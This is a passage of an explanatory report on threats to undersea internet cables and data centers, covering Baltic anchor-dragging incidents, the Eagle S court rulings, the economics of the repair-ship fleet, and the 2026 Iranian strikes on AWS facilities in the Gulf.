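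A calculation shows what such a detour does. Suppose the alternative route is 10,000 km longer in each direction. At 208,000 km per second, the speed of light in fiber, the added round-trip time is:

20,000 km ÷ 208,000 km per second ≈ 0.096 seconds

A chatbot user would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second, but a business program that has to make 100 requests to a distant database one at a time would take almost 10 seconds longer. Congestion can make both delays worse, because other traffic is taking the same detour.

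### The exercise near Svalbard

In the spring of 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States interrupted a Russian exercise near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. Two 870-mile cables, up to 2,700 meters deep, connect Svalbard to the mainland and carry data from the world's largest satellite ground station. In a Reuters report that MarineLink published in September, two anonymous Western officials said Russia's undersea warfare directorate had used deep-sea submersibles to practice deploying a new weapon. They said it could disable cables without leaving evidence of who was responsible, but would not explain how it worked.

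Russia did not damage any cable. The allies tracked the vessels and kept them from finishing the exercise, while British and Norwegian officials went to Moscow to make clear that they knew about the technology. Norway and Britain have both publicly confirmed a covert Russian operation. The claims about the weapon come only from the two officials, who may have spoken to reporters to deter Russia.

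If their account is correct, the exercise was preparation for a war with NATO. It suggests that cables are at risk even at 2,700 meters, where fishing gear and ordinary anchors cannot reach them. It does not show who was responsible for the Baltic incidents, since a government with a deep-sea weapon does not need old merchant ships and their anchors for wartime sabotage.

### Iran's threats in the Strait of Hormuz

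Iran warned in April 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, that the cables in the Strait of Hormuz were a weak point in the region's digital economy. In early May, Tasnim and Fars, two news outlets linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, argued that the Gulf's cables were in Iranian sovereign territory. Tasnim proposed charging foreign companies an initial license fee and annual renewal fees, making large technology companies obey Iranian law, and letting only Iranian firms maintain and repair the cables.

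Nobody had cut a cable in the strait by April 29, according to Dawn, even though Iranian attacks had hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates. Steptoe's analysis, written after the May threats, still treats cable damage there only as a risk. But the war has halted work on the Gulf section of 2Africa, a large new cable system.

Iran has reasons to avoid cutting submarine cables, because it and its allies also use them and the Houthis earn money from landing rights in Yemen. But Iran's government imposed a long internet blackout on its own people, so losing some connections might not deter it much. Steptoe considers accidental damage from fighting or mines the biggest immediate danger. The *Rubymar* case supports this view, because one missile led to several cable cuts that the attackers may not have planned.

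Estimates of what an attack would cost vary too much to be of much use. Fars estimated that a disruption of a few days would cost the regional and global economy tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An Emirati research center that Steptoe cites estimated that India's internet services sector alone would lose $920 million in a single day. India also has routes east through Singapore, and only about 1 percent of global internet traffic uses the strait, so the $920 million figure seems implausible unless much else fails too.

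### Why intent is hard to prove

Identifying the ship that cut a cable is often easier than determining whether the crew did it on purpose. Cable operators know almost exactly when a line went dead, and most large ships broadcast their position, so investigators can see which ships were above the cable at that moment. A missing or damaged anchor may confirm which ship was responsible. But a ship's track does not show whether someone released the anchor or it fell.

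Every merchant ship carries an anchor, so an attacker needs no special equipment. A brake and a stopper on the chain normally hold the anchor in place, but both can fail on a badly maintained ship in rough seas. A dragging anchor slows the ship, which the crew ought to notice, but they can blame the engine or the weather, as the *Eagle S* officers did. The best evidence of whether a cut was deliberate therefore tends to come from the condition of the brake and stopper, the engine records, and what the crew did when somebody called to ask about the anchor.

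Investigators also need a right to board. A country has sovereignty over the sea within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there to 200 nautical miles. In that zone it controls resources such as fish and oil, but foreign ships have much the same freedom as on the high seas. The *Eagle S* and the *Fitburg* both damaged cables in Finland's economic zone. The authorities avoided the problem with the *Eagle S* by urging its crew to sail into Finnish territorial waters, where armed units boarded the ship.

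### The *Eagle S* rulings

The legal dispute over the *Eagle S* concerns Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that article, only the ship's country of registration or the accused person's own country may bring criminal charges after a collision or other "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. Governments adopted this kind of rule in response to a 1927 judgment that let both countries involved in a collision prosecute, because they did not want captains tried in foreign courts for accidents at sea.

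The prosecution accused the three officers of deliberately neglecting their duties while knowing that the anchor gear was in poor condition, but never alleged that they had set out to damage cables. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court (Helsingin käräjäoikeus), in *Käräjäoikeuden ratkaisu Eagle S -alukseen liittyvässä rikosasiassa* (2025), announced that the anchor had fallen because its fastening broke. It dismissed the charges because it considered this an incident of navigation, which left jurisdiction to the Cook Islands, Georgia or India. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, complained that ships whose flag states did not care could now break cables without consequences.

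The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned that decision on August 27, 2026. It reasoned that a crime takes place where its effects occur as well as where the ship is, so both Finland and the Cook Islands had jurisdiction unless Article 97 took Finland's away. The court accepted that the anchor's unexpected fall and the resulting damage could be an incident of navigation. But when the Finnish authorities contacted the ship at 3:20 p.m., the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The tanker then continued for over three hours without slowing down or checking the anchors, and cut four more cables, which the court no longer considered an incident of navigation.

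The best argument for the District Court's reading is a 1956 commentary on draft articles for an earlier treaty, which gave damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident of navigation. According to the case summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime law decisions, the Court of Appeal acknowledged the commentary but did not think it changed the result. That seems reasonable, since the example does not make every case of cable damage an incident of navigation. The court also pointed out that if the ship had stopped after the call, at least the last four cables would not have been damaged.

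Even after the ruling, Finnish courts would probably lack jurisdiction over a crew that drops an anchor on one cable, calls it an accident and stops as soon as somebody asks, unless there were other evidence of intent. Because jurisdiction depends partly on whether the crew's conduct was accidental, a court may have to examine that question, which is also central to the trial, before it knows whether it can hold a trial.

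The *Eagle S* case is not over, and the Supreme Court may now have to interpret the words "incident of navigation". EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains how much depends on that phrase. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reports that the court had an application for leave to appeal before it by late October. A ruling for the officers might also help the *Fitburg*'s captain, although the District Court based its jurisdiction over him on a finding of intent. The three *Eagle S* officers have left Finland and, according to The Maritime Executive, are unlikely to return for a trial.

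### Sabotage or bad seamanship

The argument for a Russian sabotage campaign starts with several ships, most of them coming from Russian ports, that damaged cables in the same small sea within about two years. They dragged their anchors so far that a competent crew would almost certainly have noticed. The crew of the *Eagle S* gave false information, and a court has ruled that the captain and boatswain of the *Fitburg* acted intentionally. The Svalbard exercise suggests that Russia is preparing to attack cables in a war. Peacetime cuts that are easy to make and deny would let it test how quickly NATO countries respond.

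Some analysts also say that more ships are drifting, or moving slowly, over cables and pipelines, possibly to map them. Windward counted 13,079 drifting vessels in the North Sea in 2025, up 52 percent from the year before, and 18,401 in the South China Sea region, up 88 percent. This is weak evidence of mapping, because merchant ships often drift while they wait for orders or a place in port, and most of these vessels presumably had an ordinary reason. In the Baltic, where the cuts happened, the count fell 5 percent to 526.

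The argument for accidents starts from the fact that anchors break cables everywhere. The shadow fleet could explain the cluster. Sanctions have created a large market for old ships with unknown owners, who have little reason to spend money on anchor gear or good crews. More of these ships in the shallow Baltic should mean more dragged anchors, even if no government wants them. Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident the incidents were accidental and not directed by the Kremlin.

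The accident theory also fits the results. The cuts caused little disruption, but they led to months of detention for some crews and more naval patrols in waters that Russian oil exports depend on. A deliberate campaign with those effects would have done Moscow more harm than good, unless the aim was mostly to frighten people or gather information.

The four Baltic cases may have different explanations. The *Eagle S* case looks like an equipment failure that the crew made much worse by lying or not checking. The *Fitburg* is the strongest case for a deliberate act, because the anchor was secure and the lock worked. It came to court after the officials had given their more relaxed assessment. If the verdict survives the appeal, it will be hard to maintain that all the incidents were accidents. But a captain can act deliberately without orders from a government, and no court ruling so far has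 established that Russia or China directed a crew to cut a cable.

### Who loses service after a cut

Cable cuts have done little harm in well-connected places. Finland lost four telecom cables and a power cable in a single day, and the District Court found that the effects on its energy supply and telecommunications were too small to meet the legal definition of sabotage. The Court of Appeal later overturned the judgment on jurisdiction, but the finding is consistent with what happened in Lithuania and on Taiwan's main island, where operators quickly rerouted traffic. The longest and most expensive interruptions in the Baltic affected a gas pipeline and a power cable, because gas and electricity are much harder to reroute than internet traffic.

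The Matsu Islands had two cables, and losing both left people with poor service for weeks. Tonga, a Pacific island nation, had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and restoring the connection took about five weeks. Satellites can provide such places with basic communications, but they can't replace a cable for large amounts of data. According to Steptoe, each of the 2Africa cable's 16 fiber pairs can carry as much data as about a million satellite internet connections.

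The Gulf states are somewhere in between. Steptoe warns that cuts in the Strait of Hormuz would effectively disconnect some of them, while the experts in Dawn's report expect land links to prevent a complete loss. The second view seems better supported, since there are land connections through Saudi Arabia. But a company selling computing power to customers abroad needs more than a congested backup link. A data center in Abu Dhabi could keep serving local users through almost any cable failure at sea, but its customers in Europe would depend on the Red Sea route that failed in 2024 and 2025.

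## How cables are repaired and protected

The harm from a cut cable depends largely on how long it stays broken. A repair takes about two weeks if a ship is free and no government delays the permits. But there are few repair ships, and each can work on only one fault at a time, so when many cables break at once, most have to wait.

### A repair, step by step

Engineers on shore first work out where the damage is. If a fiber has snapped, they can send a pulse of light down it and time the reflection from the break. A reflection that returns after 5 milliseconds puts the break at:

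208,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds ÷ 2 = 520 km

Many faults leave the fibers intact. Long cables also carry electricity to power repeaters, the amplifiers that boost the light signal. If the insulation tears, current leaks into the sea, which engineers call a shunt fault. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) estimates that about half of all faults are shunt faults. Equipment on shore can compensate for some leaks, so a damaged cable may keep working until a repair ship is free.

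The cable's owner then calls the company it pays to keep a ship ready. *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair* (Kang, 2026) describes the repair. The ship collects spare cable and sails to the fault. In shallow water, the crew uses a remotely operated vehicle, a robot on a tether, to bring up the cable. In deep water, they drag a hook called a grapnel along the seabed to catch, cut and raise it. They tie one end to a buoy, fetch the other and remove the damaged section. Then they splice in new cable, test it and lower it back to the seabed. Splicing is slow because the crew has to fuse each fiber and rebuild the power conductor and insulation around it. The work also requires waves below about 3 meters.

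Repairs make a cable longer because a cable on the seabed doesn't have enough slack for its two ends to meet at the surface. The crew inserts a piece about three times as long as the water is deep. A repair at 5,000 meters uses about 15 km of spare cable and sometimes an extra repeater.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Locate the fault from shore | Usually hours |
| Obtain permits | No permit needed in Australia or New Zealand; six to seven weeks in a recent Indonesian case |
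| Get the ship under way | About a day, or longer if the spares are elsewhere |
| Sail to the fault | Seven to eight days on average, up to two weeks |
| Lift the ends, splice, test and relay | Five to seven days in good conditions |

Without a permit delay, these times add up to about 15 days, which is also the average for the North Atlantic according to *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration* (Panayamadam, 2026). The average in the Asia-Pacific region is 30 days or more.

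Permits explain some of the difference. Indonesia allows only ships with an Indonesian flag and crew to repair cables in its waters, and no ship will set out until it has a permit. *Update on routes to Singapore and Southeast Asia*, a notice from the Australian internet provider Neptune, describes a fault on December 3 in the Indigo-West cable between Australia and Singapore. The repair team still had only a tentative schedule in late January 2026. In the worst case on record, a repair took 947 days entirely because of regulatory delay. Panayamadam argues that permit reform would speed up repairs sooner and more cheaply than new ships would. That is probably true for ordinary faults, but if dozens of cables failed at once, the shortage of ships would matter more.

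### The fleet as a queue

Published counts of repair ships range from under 20 to about 60, mostly because they measure different things. Constable and colleagues found 62 ships that lay or repair telecom cables. Of these, 26 mainly lay new cables, 19 have maintenance contracts and 17 switch between the two. Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet* reports about 60 ships, with fewer than 20 used only for repairs. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) gives 22, and Digital Watch's *Panel 1*, a summary of a conference discussion, gives about 20, both close to the 19 with maintenance contracts. Other ships could help in a long crisis, but many would first have to leave other jobs.

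With 22 ships and 200 faults a year, the average workload is light:

200 faults ÷ 22 ships ≈ 9 repairs per ship per year

If each repair took ten days, each ship would be busy for only about 90 days a year. But slightly more than half of all repairs are in Southeast Asia, where ships are often in use 80 to 90 percent of the time. A couple of ships in the Pacific make only two repairs a year.

Constable and colleagues treat 60 percent as the highest level of use that keeps the risk of queues low. A standard formula from queueing theory shows why. If a region has one ship, faults occur at random and repair times vary widely, the average wait before a repair starts is:

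average repair time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

For ten-day repairs, a cable waits an average of 15 days for a ship that is busy 60 percent of the time and 57 days for one that is busy 85 percent of the time. Waits are shorter when several ships share the work, but they still rise steeply as the ships approach full use.

The same reasoning applies to an attack. Suppose somebody cuts 30 cables within reach of three ships, and each repair takes ten days including the voyage. Each ship has ten cables to fix, one after another, so the last repairs finish after:

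30 cuts ÷ 3 ships × 10 days = 100 days

The average cable in the example is out for 55 days if each repair takes ten days, which may be optimistic. Constable and colleagues forecast that 287 repairs in 2040 will require 21.7 ships, each busy 60 percent of the time, which implies that an average repair occupies a ship for about 17 days. At that rate, the last cable in the example would be out for 170 days.

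Ships from other regions can shorten the queue. After earthquakes near Taiwan damaged nine cable systems in 2006, 11 ships gathered and finished the repairs in 49 days. The simple calculation, with each ship repairing at most one cable, would have predicted ten days because it leaves out longer voyages and cables that break in several places.

An attacker could also keep cutting cables during the repairs. Three ships that each take ten days per repair can restore about two cables a week, so the backlog would grow if the attacker cut cables faster than that. This would be hard to do with merchant ships once navies started looking for them, but in an open war a country could use submarines or attack the repair ships.

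The order of repairs matters too, since the first few cables repaired may carry the most important traffic. Commercial contracts usually set that order, often by which owner reported a fault first, though a complete outage takes priority over a shunt fault that still lets traffic through. Owners can also negotiate the order with one another, but governments normally have no say in it.

### Old ships and scarce crews

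By 2040, 64 percent of cable maintenance ships will be near the end of a 40-year service life. Constable and colleagues estimate that the industry needs to replace 15 of them by then and may need at least five more in Asia, at a total cost of roughly $3 billion. Cable companies already invest $4 billion to $5 billion a year, mostly in new cables. Shipowners are cautious about investing in maintenance ships because maintenance contracts typically last only five years, and in the South Pacific a ship can earn about four times as much per day laying cable as repairing it.

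New ships will not be enough without trained crews. Each ship needs 50 to 60 people, and a cable engineer takes seven to ten years to become fully competent. In an industry survey that Kang cites, the share of respondents who considered the supply of skilled labor insufficient rose from 43 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2025.

### Ships that may not come

Existing repair ships may still be unavailable for political reasons. Under the Yokohama Zone agreement, which covers part of the Pacific, cable owners rely on three repair companies. One is the Shanghai-based S.B. Submarine Systems, which a Chinese state-owned telecom group ultimately controls. It has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta. Nikolich and Gallo point out that in a war over Taiwan, Beijing could delay repairs by keeping the company's ships in port. US officials also worry that Chinese crews could tamper with cables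 to spy on their traffic. Excluding the Chinese ships would reduce this threat to confidentiality, but it would lengthen the repair queue unless other ships were added.

Danger hinders cable repairs in the Gulf. In May 2026 the analytics firm Windward claimed that Alcatel Submarine Networks, a large French cable company, had paused all repairs in the region after Iran announced fees on cables. The claim remains uncertain because Alcatel had not answered questions from the Emirati newspaper The National. But the company had already stopped laying the Gulf section of the 2Africa cable in March, and Scientific American reports that only one repair ship is inside the Gulf. Windward's warning that new faults "could now become permanent" is an exaggeration, since repairs can resume when it is safe.

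The Red Sea provides firmer evidence that conflict can delay repairs. In April, The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) reported that the SMW5 cable was still working poorly because repair ships could not safely reach electrical faults there. A repair ship must stay in one place for days with equipment on the seabed, so it cannot easily flee. It is also unlikely to get affordable insurance for a war zone.

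### Tonga in 2022 and Vietnam in 2023

The eruption near Tonga in January 2022 set off fast-moving flows of sediment that broke both the country's international cable and a domestic cable between its islands. Repairing the international cable took five weeks and depended on 59 km of cable supplied by a company in New Caledonia and three repair kits donated by another cable operator.

The domestic cable took almost 18 months to fix because the flows had destroyed 110 km of it. No depot had that much spare cable, and making new cable can take six to nine months. A second ship would not have helped, so the 100-day calculation could be far too optimistic after a disaster that destroys long stretches of cable.

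Anchors, fishing gear and technical faults disabled or damaged all five of Vietnam's international cables within a few months. By February 22, 2023, four were awaiting repair and the fifth was working at reduced capacity, according to CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resiliency in the Face of Disruptions* (2023). Full restoration took about nine months because the region's repair ships were busy elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the faults were deliberate. The case suggests that in a busy region, even ordinary accidents can create a repair backlog that lasts most of a year.

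### Burial and armor

Most cable damage occurs in water less than 200 meters deep, where fishing gear and anchors can reach the seabed. Builders therefore wrap cables there in steel wire and bury them where they can. TeleGeography calculates that burial accounts for 60 percent of installation costs, although only 12 percent of the global network is buried.

Burial probably prevents many accidents. Constable and colleagues think it is one reason the yearly number of faults has not risen as the network has grown. However, they also credit better routes, the retirement of fault-prone cables and warnings to ships, and the data do not separate these effects. A large anchor can still dig up or break a buried cable. Burial can also lengthen a repair, because the crew may have to rebury the cable.

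Australia, New Zealand and the Solomon Islands restrict anchoring and fishing in cable protection zones. These zones can reduce accidents, but they also reveal the cables' location to attackers and can crowd cables closer together.

None of these measures protects the landing stations. Constable considers the stations more vulnerable than the cables in a war with Iran, because a drone can hit a building on the coast and Iran could choose a station whose loss would not cut its own connections.

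### Spare routes and spare capacity

The best-supported protection is a second route with enough spare capacity to carry the traffic from the first. It works against both accidents and attacks, without anyone having to identify who caused the damage. But the second cable has to keep working until the first is repaired. In 2022 the Shetland Islands in Scotland lost one of their two cables with little disruption, but the other failed five days later and the islands were largely cut off.

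The Matsu Islands, which also had two cables, show how much repair time matters. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* counts 27 cuts there between 2018 and 2022, an average of 2.7 per cable per year. If a repair takes 30 days and the cuts are independent, the expected number of cuts to the second cable while the first is out is:

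2.7 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.22

That means about a 1 in 5 chance of losing both cables. Cutting the repair time to 15 days would reduce it to about 1 in 10. If one ship can damage both cables on the same trip, the risk is higher with either repair time.

The spare route also needs enough capacity for the extra traffic. Suppose four equal cables each run at 60 percent of capacity. If one fails, the other three can take over its traffic and run at 80 percent. If two fail, the remaining two would have to run at 120 percent, so users would face congestion or lose connections. The Gulf may already be close to that limit. The security firm FastNetMon found in April 2026 that one major Gulf cable was already running at its maximum design capacity and another was congested with traffic from delayed or damaged systems, according to The Maritime Executive.

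### Sensors and naval patrols

Fiber-optic cables can also work as sensors. In distributed acoustic sensing, equipment on shore sends laser pulses down a fiber and measures the faint light that scatters back. Vibrations from a dragging anchor change that light, and the time it takes to return shows where the anchor is to within meters. A simpler method monitors the polarization of light that already carries traffic. It works along the full length of a cable but gives a much rougher location.

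A warning prevents damage only if somebody acts on it. In August 2025 New Zealand began testing a system that combines ship-tracking data with staff who broadcast warnings to ships near cables. This should help when a crew has made a mistake, but the crews of the *Fitburg* and the *Eagle S* kept going after the Finnish authorities contacted them. In such cases somebody still has to stop the ship, though sensors can give prosecutors better evidence.

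In January 2025, NATO began Baltic Sentry, an operation to patrol the Baltic with warships, aircraft and naval drones. The patrols have a real chance of limiting damage there, because dragging an anchor for 50 miles at 10 knots takes over four hours. They did not prevent the *Fitburg* incident that December, though Finland seized the ship quickly. There have been too few incidents to tell whether the operation deterred others. The interrupted Russian exercise near Svalbard is better evidence that navies can disrupt a planned operation at sea, but in that case they knew where to look, and they cannot watch the world's 1.5 million km of cables all the time.

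### Satellite backup

Satellite capacity is expensive, so operators in the Pacific islands typically buy enough backup for only 10 to 15 percent of their traffic, mainly for banks, airlines and government services. Even limited backup can help considerably. After the Matsu Islands added microwave links and tested low-orbit satellites, cable faults in 2025 caused less disruption than those in 2023.

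How useful satellites are for AI depends on the task. A provider could keep a chatbot running by giving its small text messages priority over video. But sending the 28-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example over a 1-gigabit-per-second satellite link would take about two and a half days, even with no other traffic.

### Government repair ships

Governments are starting to pay for repair capacity because companies have little reason to keep ships idle for a war. The United States pays a $5 million annual retainer for each of two American cable ships in its Cable Security Fleet, which must be available when the government needs them. The Navy retired its own cable ship, *Zeus*, in 2025. Nikolich and Gallo want a larger fleet and a federal authority that could decide which cables to fix first. However, Kang found that the government had requested no new funding for the program from 2027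 onward.

Extra ships would help during a surge of cuts. In the example with 30 cuts, adding two ships to the original three would reduce the last cable's outage from 100 days to 60. But the same two ships could not serve the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. A new repair ship costs about $105 million to $180 million and takes three to five years to build, so a government would have to order one before a crisis.

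The European Union is trying a cheaper approach, which is to keep repair equipment at ports for crews to install on suitable ships. The EU's Action Plan on Cable Security brings digital infrastructure funding to roughly €1 billion, according to the European Institute for Asian Studies (EIAS, 2026). In February 2026, the European Commission's experts added a list of recommended security measures, and the Commission announced €347 million for cable projects. Of this, €20 million, or less than 6 percent, is for the port equipment. Kang explains that crews should be able to install the equipment within three days. This could add repair ships quickly if governments prepare the ships in advance and train enough crews, but so far it is only a planned pilot.

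### New laws and their limits

The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses cables that land in the United States, tightened its rules in June 2026. iTnews' *US FCC toughens submarine communication cable rules* reports that the changes will make it harder for Chinese companies to supply equipment. This may reduce the risk of spying or tampering through that equipment, but it does not protect cables from damage by anchors.

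Britain's proposed changes are broader. *Critical Undersea Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), published on October 22, calls for new criminal offenses, security duties for telecom cable operators and powers for ministers to intervene. The maximum prison sentence would be 14 years for deliberate damage, ten for reckless damage and two for gross negligence (Martin, *UK proposes 14-year prison terms for undersea cable sabotage*, 2026). Fines would be unlimited. The current law, from 1885, allows five years in prison for deliberate damage and a maximum fine of £1,000, a tiny fraction of what repairs cost. None of the changes is in force, and the public consultation runs until January 14, 2027.

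The UK government would also be able to direct repair companies on national security grounds, which could let it change the order of repairs. Ministers could order telecom companies to shut off connectivity (Pearce, 2026, *UK to introduce new laws to protect subsea cable systems*). A company that serves British users from abroad would therefore have to plan for a shutoff order as well as a broken cable. Separate rules would cover fiber sensing, because its data could reveal sensitive activity at sea.

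Critics doubt that longer prison sentences will deter much sabotage. Euronews' *Why the UK wants to jail undersea cable saboteurs* (2026) reports industry warnings that stronger rules alone cannot prevent widespread disruption. CircleID's *UK Proposes Tougher Undersea Cable Security Laws and Emergency Intervention Powers* raises questions about the cost to operators and whether enough repair capacity is ready.

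The recent cases support the critics. The captain of the *Fitburg* received a shorter sentence than Britain's 1885 law already allows. In the other Baltic cases, the main obstacles were proving intent and establishing jurisdiction, and a longer maximum sentence would not help with either. The proposed penalties for recklessness would probably help more, since prosecutors would not have to prove that a captain meant to break a cable. But they would still need the right to try a foreign crew for acts outside territorial waters.

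In *Closing Legal Loopholes that Endanger Subsea Cable Infrastructure*, Check (2026) proposes strict liability, better monitoring and tougher penalties. Under strict liability, those responsible for a ship would have to pay for damage even if nobody could prove the crew was at fault. This would give respectable shipping companies and their insurers a strong reason to maintain anchor gear. It would have less effect on the shadow fleet, whose owners are hard to identify and may have few assets a court can seize.

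## Strikes, fires and power failures at data centers

A missile, fire or power failure at a data center can stop its chips, whereas a cable fault interrupts traffic but leaves the chips at both ends working. Repairing the data center may also take longer than repairing any cable, because large data centers depend on electrical equipment that manufacturers build to order.

### What a site needs to keep running

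Electricity reaches a large compute site over high-voltage lines. Transformers reduce the voltage, and switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, divides the power among the buildings. Most data centers also have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that takes over within milliseconds if the grid fails. The batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes, which gives generators time to start.

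Even a few minutes of backup takes a lot of batteries. A site that uses 1,000 MW would need, for ten minutes:

1,000 MW × 10/60 hours ≈ 167 MWh

The batteries of about 2,200 electric cars hold that much energy, and operators usually store it inside or next to the buildings it protects.

Some AI sites lack much of the usual backup power equipment. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Fairwater campus in Atlanta had no on-site generators or uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips, because the local grid was reliable and leaving them out saved money. A grid failure there would probably stop a training run immediately.

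The table gives rough figures for a large site with ordinary backup.

| What the site loses | How soon work stops | Time to repair or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | When the generators run out of fuel, often after one to four days without deliveries | Hours to days for a damaged line |
| Main transformers | The same as for grid supply | Weeks if crews can repair them, two years or more for new ones |
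| Generators or batteries | Not until the grid fails | Months for batteries, up to two years for large generators |
| Cooling | Seconds to minutes | Hours for a pump or valve, many months for new chillers |
| All fiber entrances | At once for inference; a training run inside the site can continue | Hours to days |
| Staff | When something breaks that nobody can fix remotely | As soon as it is safe to return |

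Transformers are the best-known bottleneck. In mid-2025 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks, about two and a half years. An owner with a spare, or with another campus under construction, may be able to replace one much sooner.

Cooling failures leave the least time to react. Suppose a rack of AI chips releases 130 kilowatts of heat into a loop with 200 kg of water, and the chillers stop while the pumps keep running. It takes 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C, so the loop warms by 20°C in:

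200 × 4.2 × 20 ÷ 130 ≈ 129 seconds

If the pumps stop too, the chips have to shut off within seconds. DevOps Daily's blog post *When One Data Center Room Got Hot* (2026) describes a failure in Northern Virginia in May 2026, when cooling began to fail in one hall belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Racks lost power within minutes, and the cooling was not stable again for more than 20 hours. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was offline for more than five of those hours.

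Backup power sometimes fails when a site needs it. During a storm in Northern Virginia in 2012, a voltage spike made two AWS data centers switch to their generators. AWS later said that the generators at one of them started but could not hold a steady voltage, so the servers ran on batteries. When the grid failed again, the batteries began to run out after about seven minutes. In Sydney in 2016, bad weather disabled a substation that supplied several AWS facilities, and the backup power at one of them did not work as designed. In both cases the grid problem affected several buildings, but only the one with faulty backup equipment lost power.

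### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, what AWS at first called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off both the grid power and the generators, according to AWS updates in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026). Five hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power. The grid and generators normally count as separate power sources, but the fire made both too dangerous to use.

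AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. The first strike disabled one of the three zones in the UAE region, and a second zone failed soon afterward. On Monday, March 2, a zone in the Bahrain region also went offline. The Stack reported that AWS took nearly 36 hours from the first report of trouble to confirm that drones were responsible. Drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE, and one had come down close to a third facility in Bahrain.

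The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power to the equipment inside, and in some places water used to fight the fires did further damage. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 AWS services were down. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem among the businesses affected. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the few companies that run clouds on a global scale.

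*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian 2026) describes the disruption as both regional and global. *Iran's revenge* (Chan 2026) calls it localized and limited compared with earlier AWS outages, which came from software faults and affected users around the world. Chan's description seems more accurate, since nearly all the businesses known to have had trouble operate mainly in the Gulf.

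Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts work for the US military there. Amazon declined to comment on that. An Air Force contractor told the news site DefenseScoop that sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, but that the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

### Seven months of repairs and further attacks

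AWS's advice to customers became more urgent as the damage grew. In the first hours, it suggested using other zones in the same region. By March 3, it was telling them to back up their data and move their work to other parts of the world.

In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* quotes an internal Amazon memo from this period that described some zones as "hard down" and others as impaired but functioning, and gave no date for a return to normal. On April 30 the company announced that restoration would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Amazon had suspended billing in both regions, and its status page still listed 31 disrupted services. In an update included in Tom's Hardware's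 *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026), AWS acknowledged that some customers' work still ran normally in the UAE region, but the company no longer considered the region reliable.

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. Iranian state media then claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain site. Amazon had not confirmed the claim when Tom's Hardware reported it in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). Even if the claim is true, the new strike interrupted little, because the region was already offline and customers had moved elsewhere.

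On September 15, AWS announced that some customer data was permanently lost. It could not restore anything stored only in the Emirates zone that was hit first or only in the Bahrain region. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes both notices. Most customers had already rebuilt their systems in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS has not disclosed how many customers lost data or how much they lost, as CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* notes.

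StatusGator's copy of the full UAE notice also lists the region's other two zones as affected. Only two of the three zones were down in March, so by September the damage or its consequences had reached the whole region.

As of mid-September, AWS had no completion date for restoring its Emirates or Bahrain regions. It was replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised an update on that region "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Some of the delay may be due to the risk of another attack rather than to construction, since a company has little reason to install expensive new servers in a building that Iran may hit again.

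The advice to migrate would be hard to follow at a site that holds frontier model weights. Defenses against theft are designed to prevent hurried transfers of terabytes abroad, and a limit on outbound data could make the copying too slow to finish in time. A developer can avoid this problem by storing a guarded copy elsewhere before an emergency.

### Zones that fail together

AWS keeps the zones of a region a "meaningful distance" apart but within 100 km of each other. The upper limit exists because much longer distances would slow down software that waits for a second zone to store each change before confirming it to the user. At 100 km, a signal takes only about a millisecond to travel through fiber and back.

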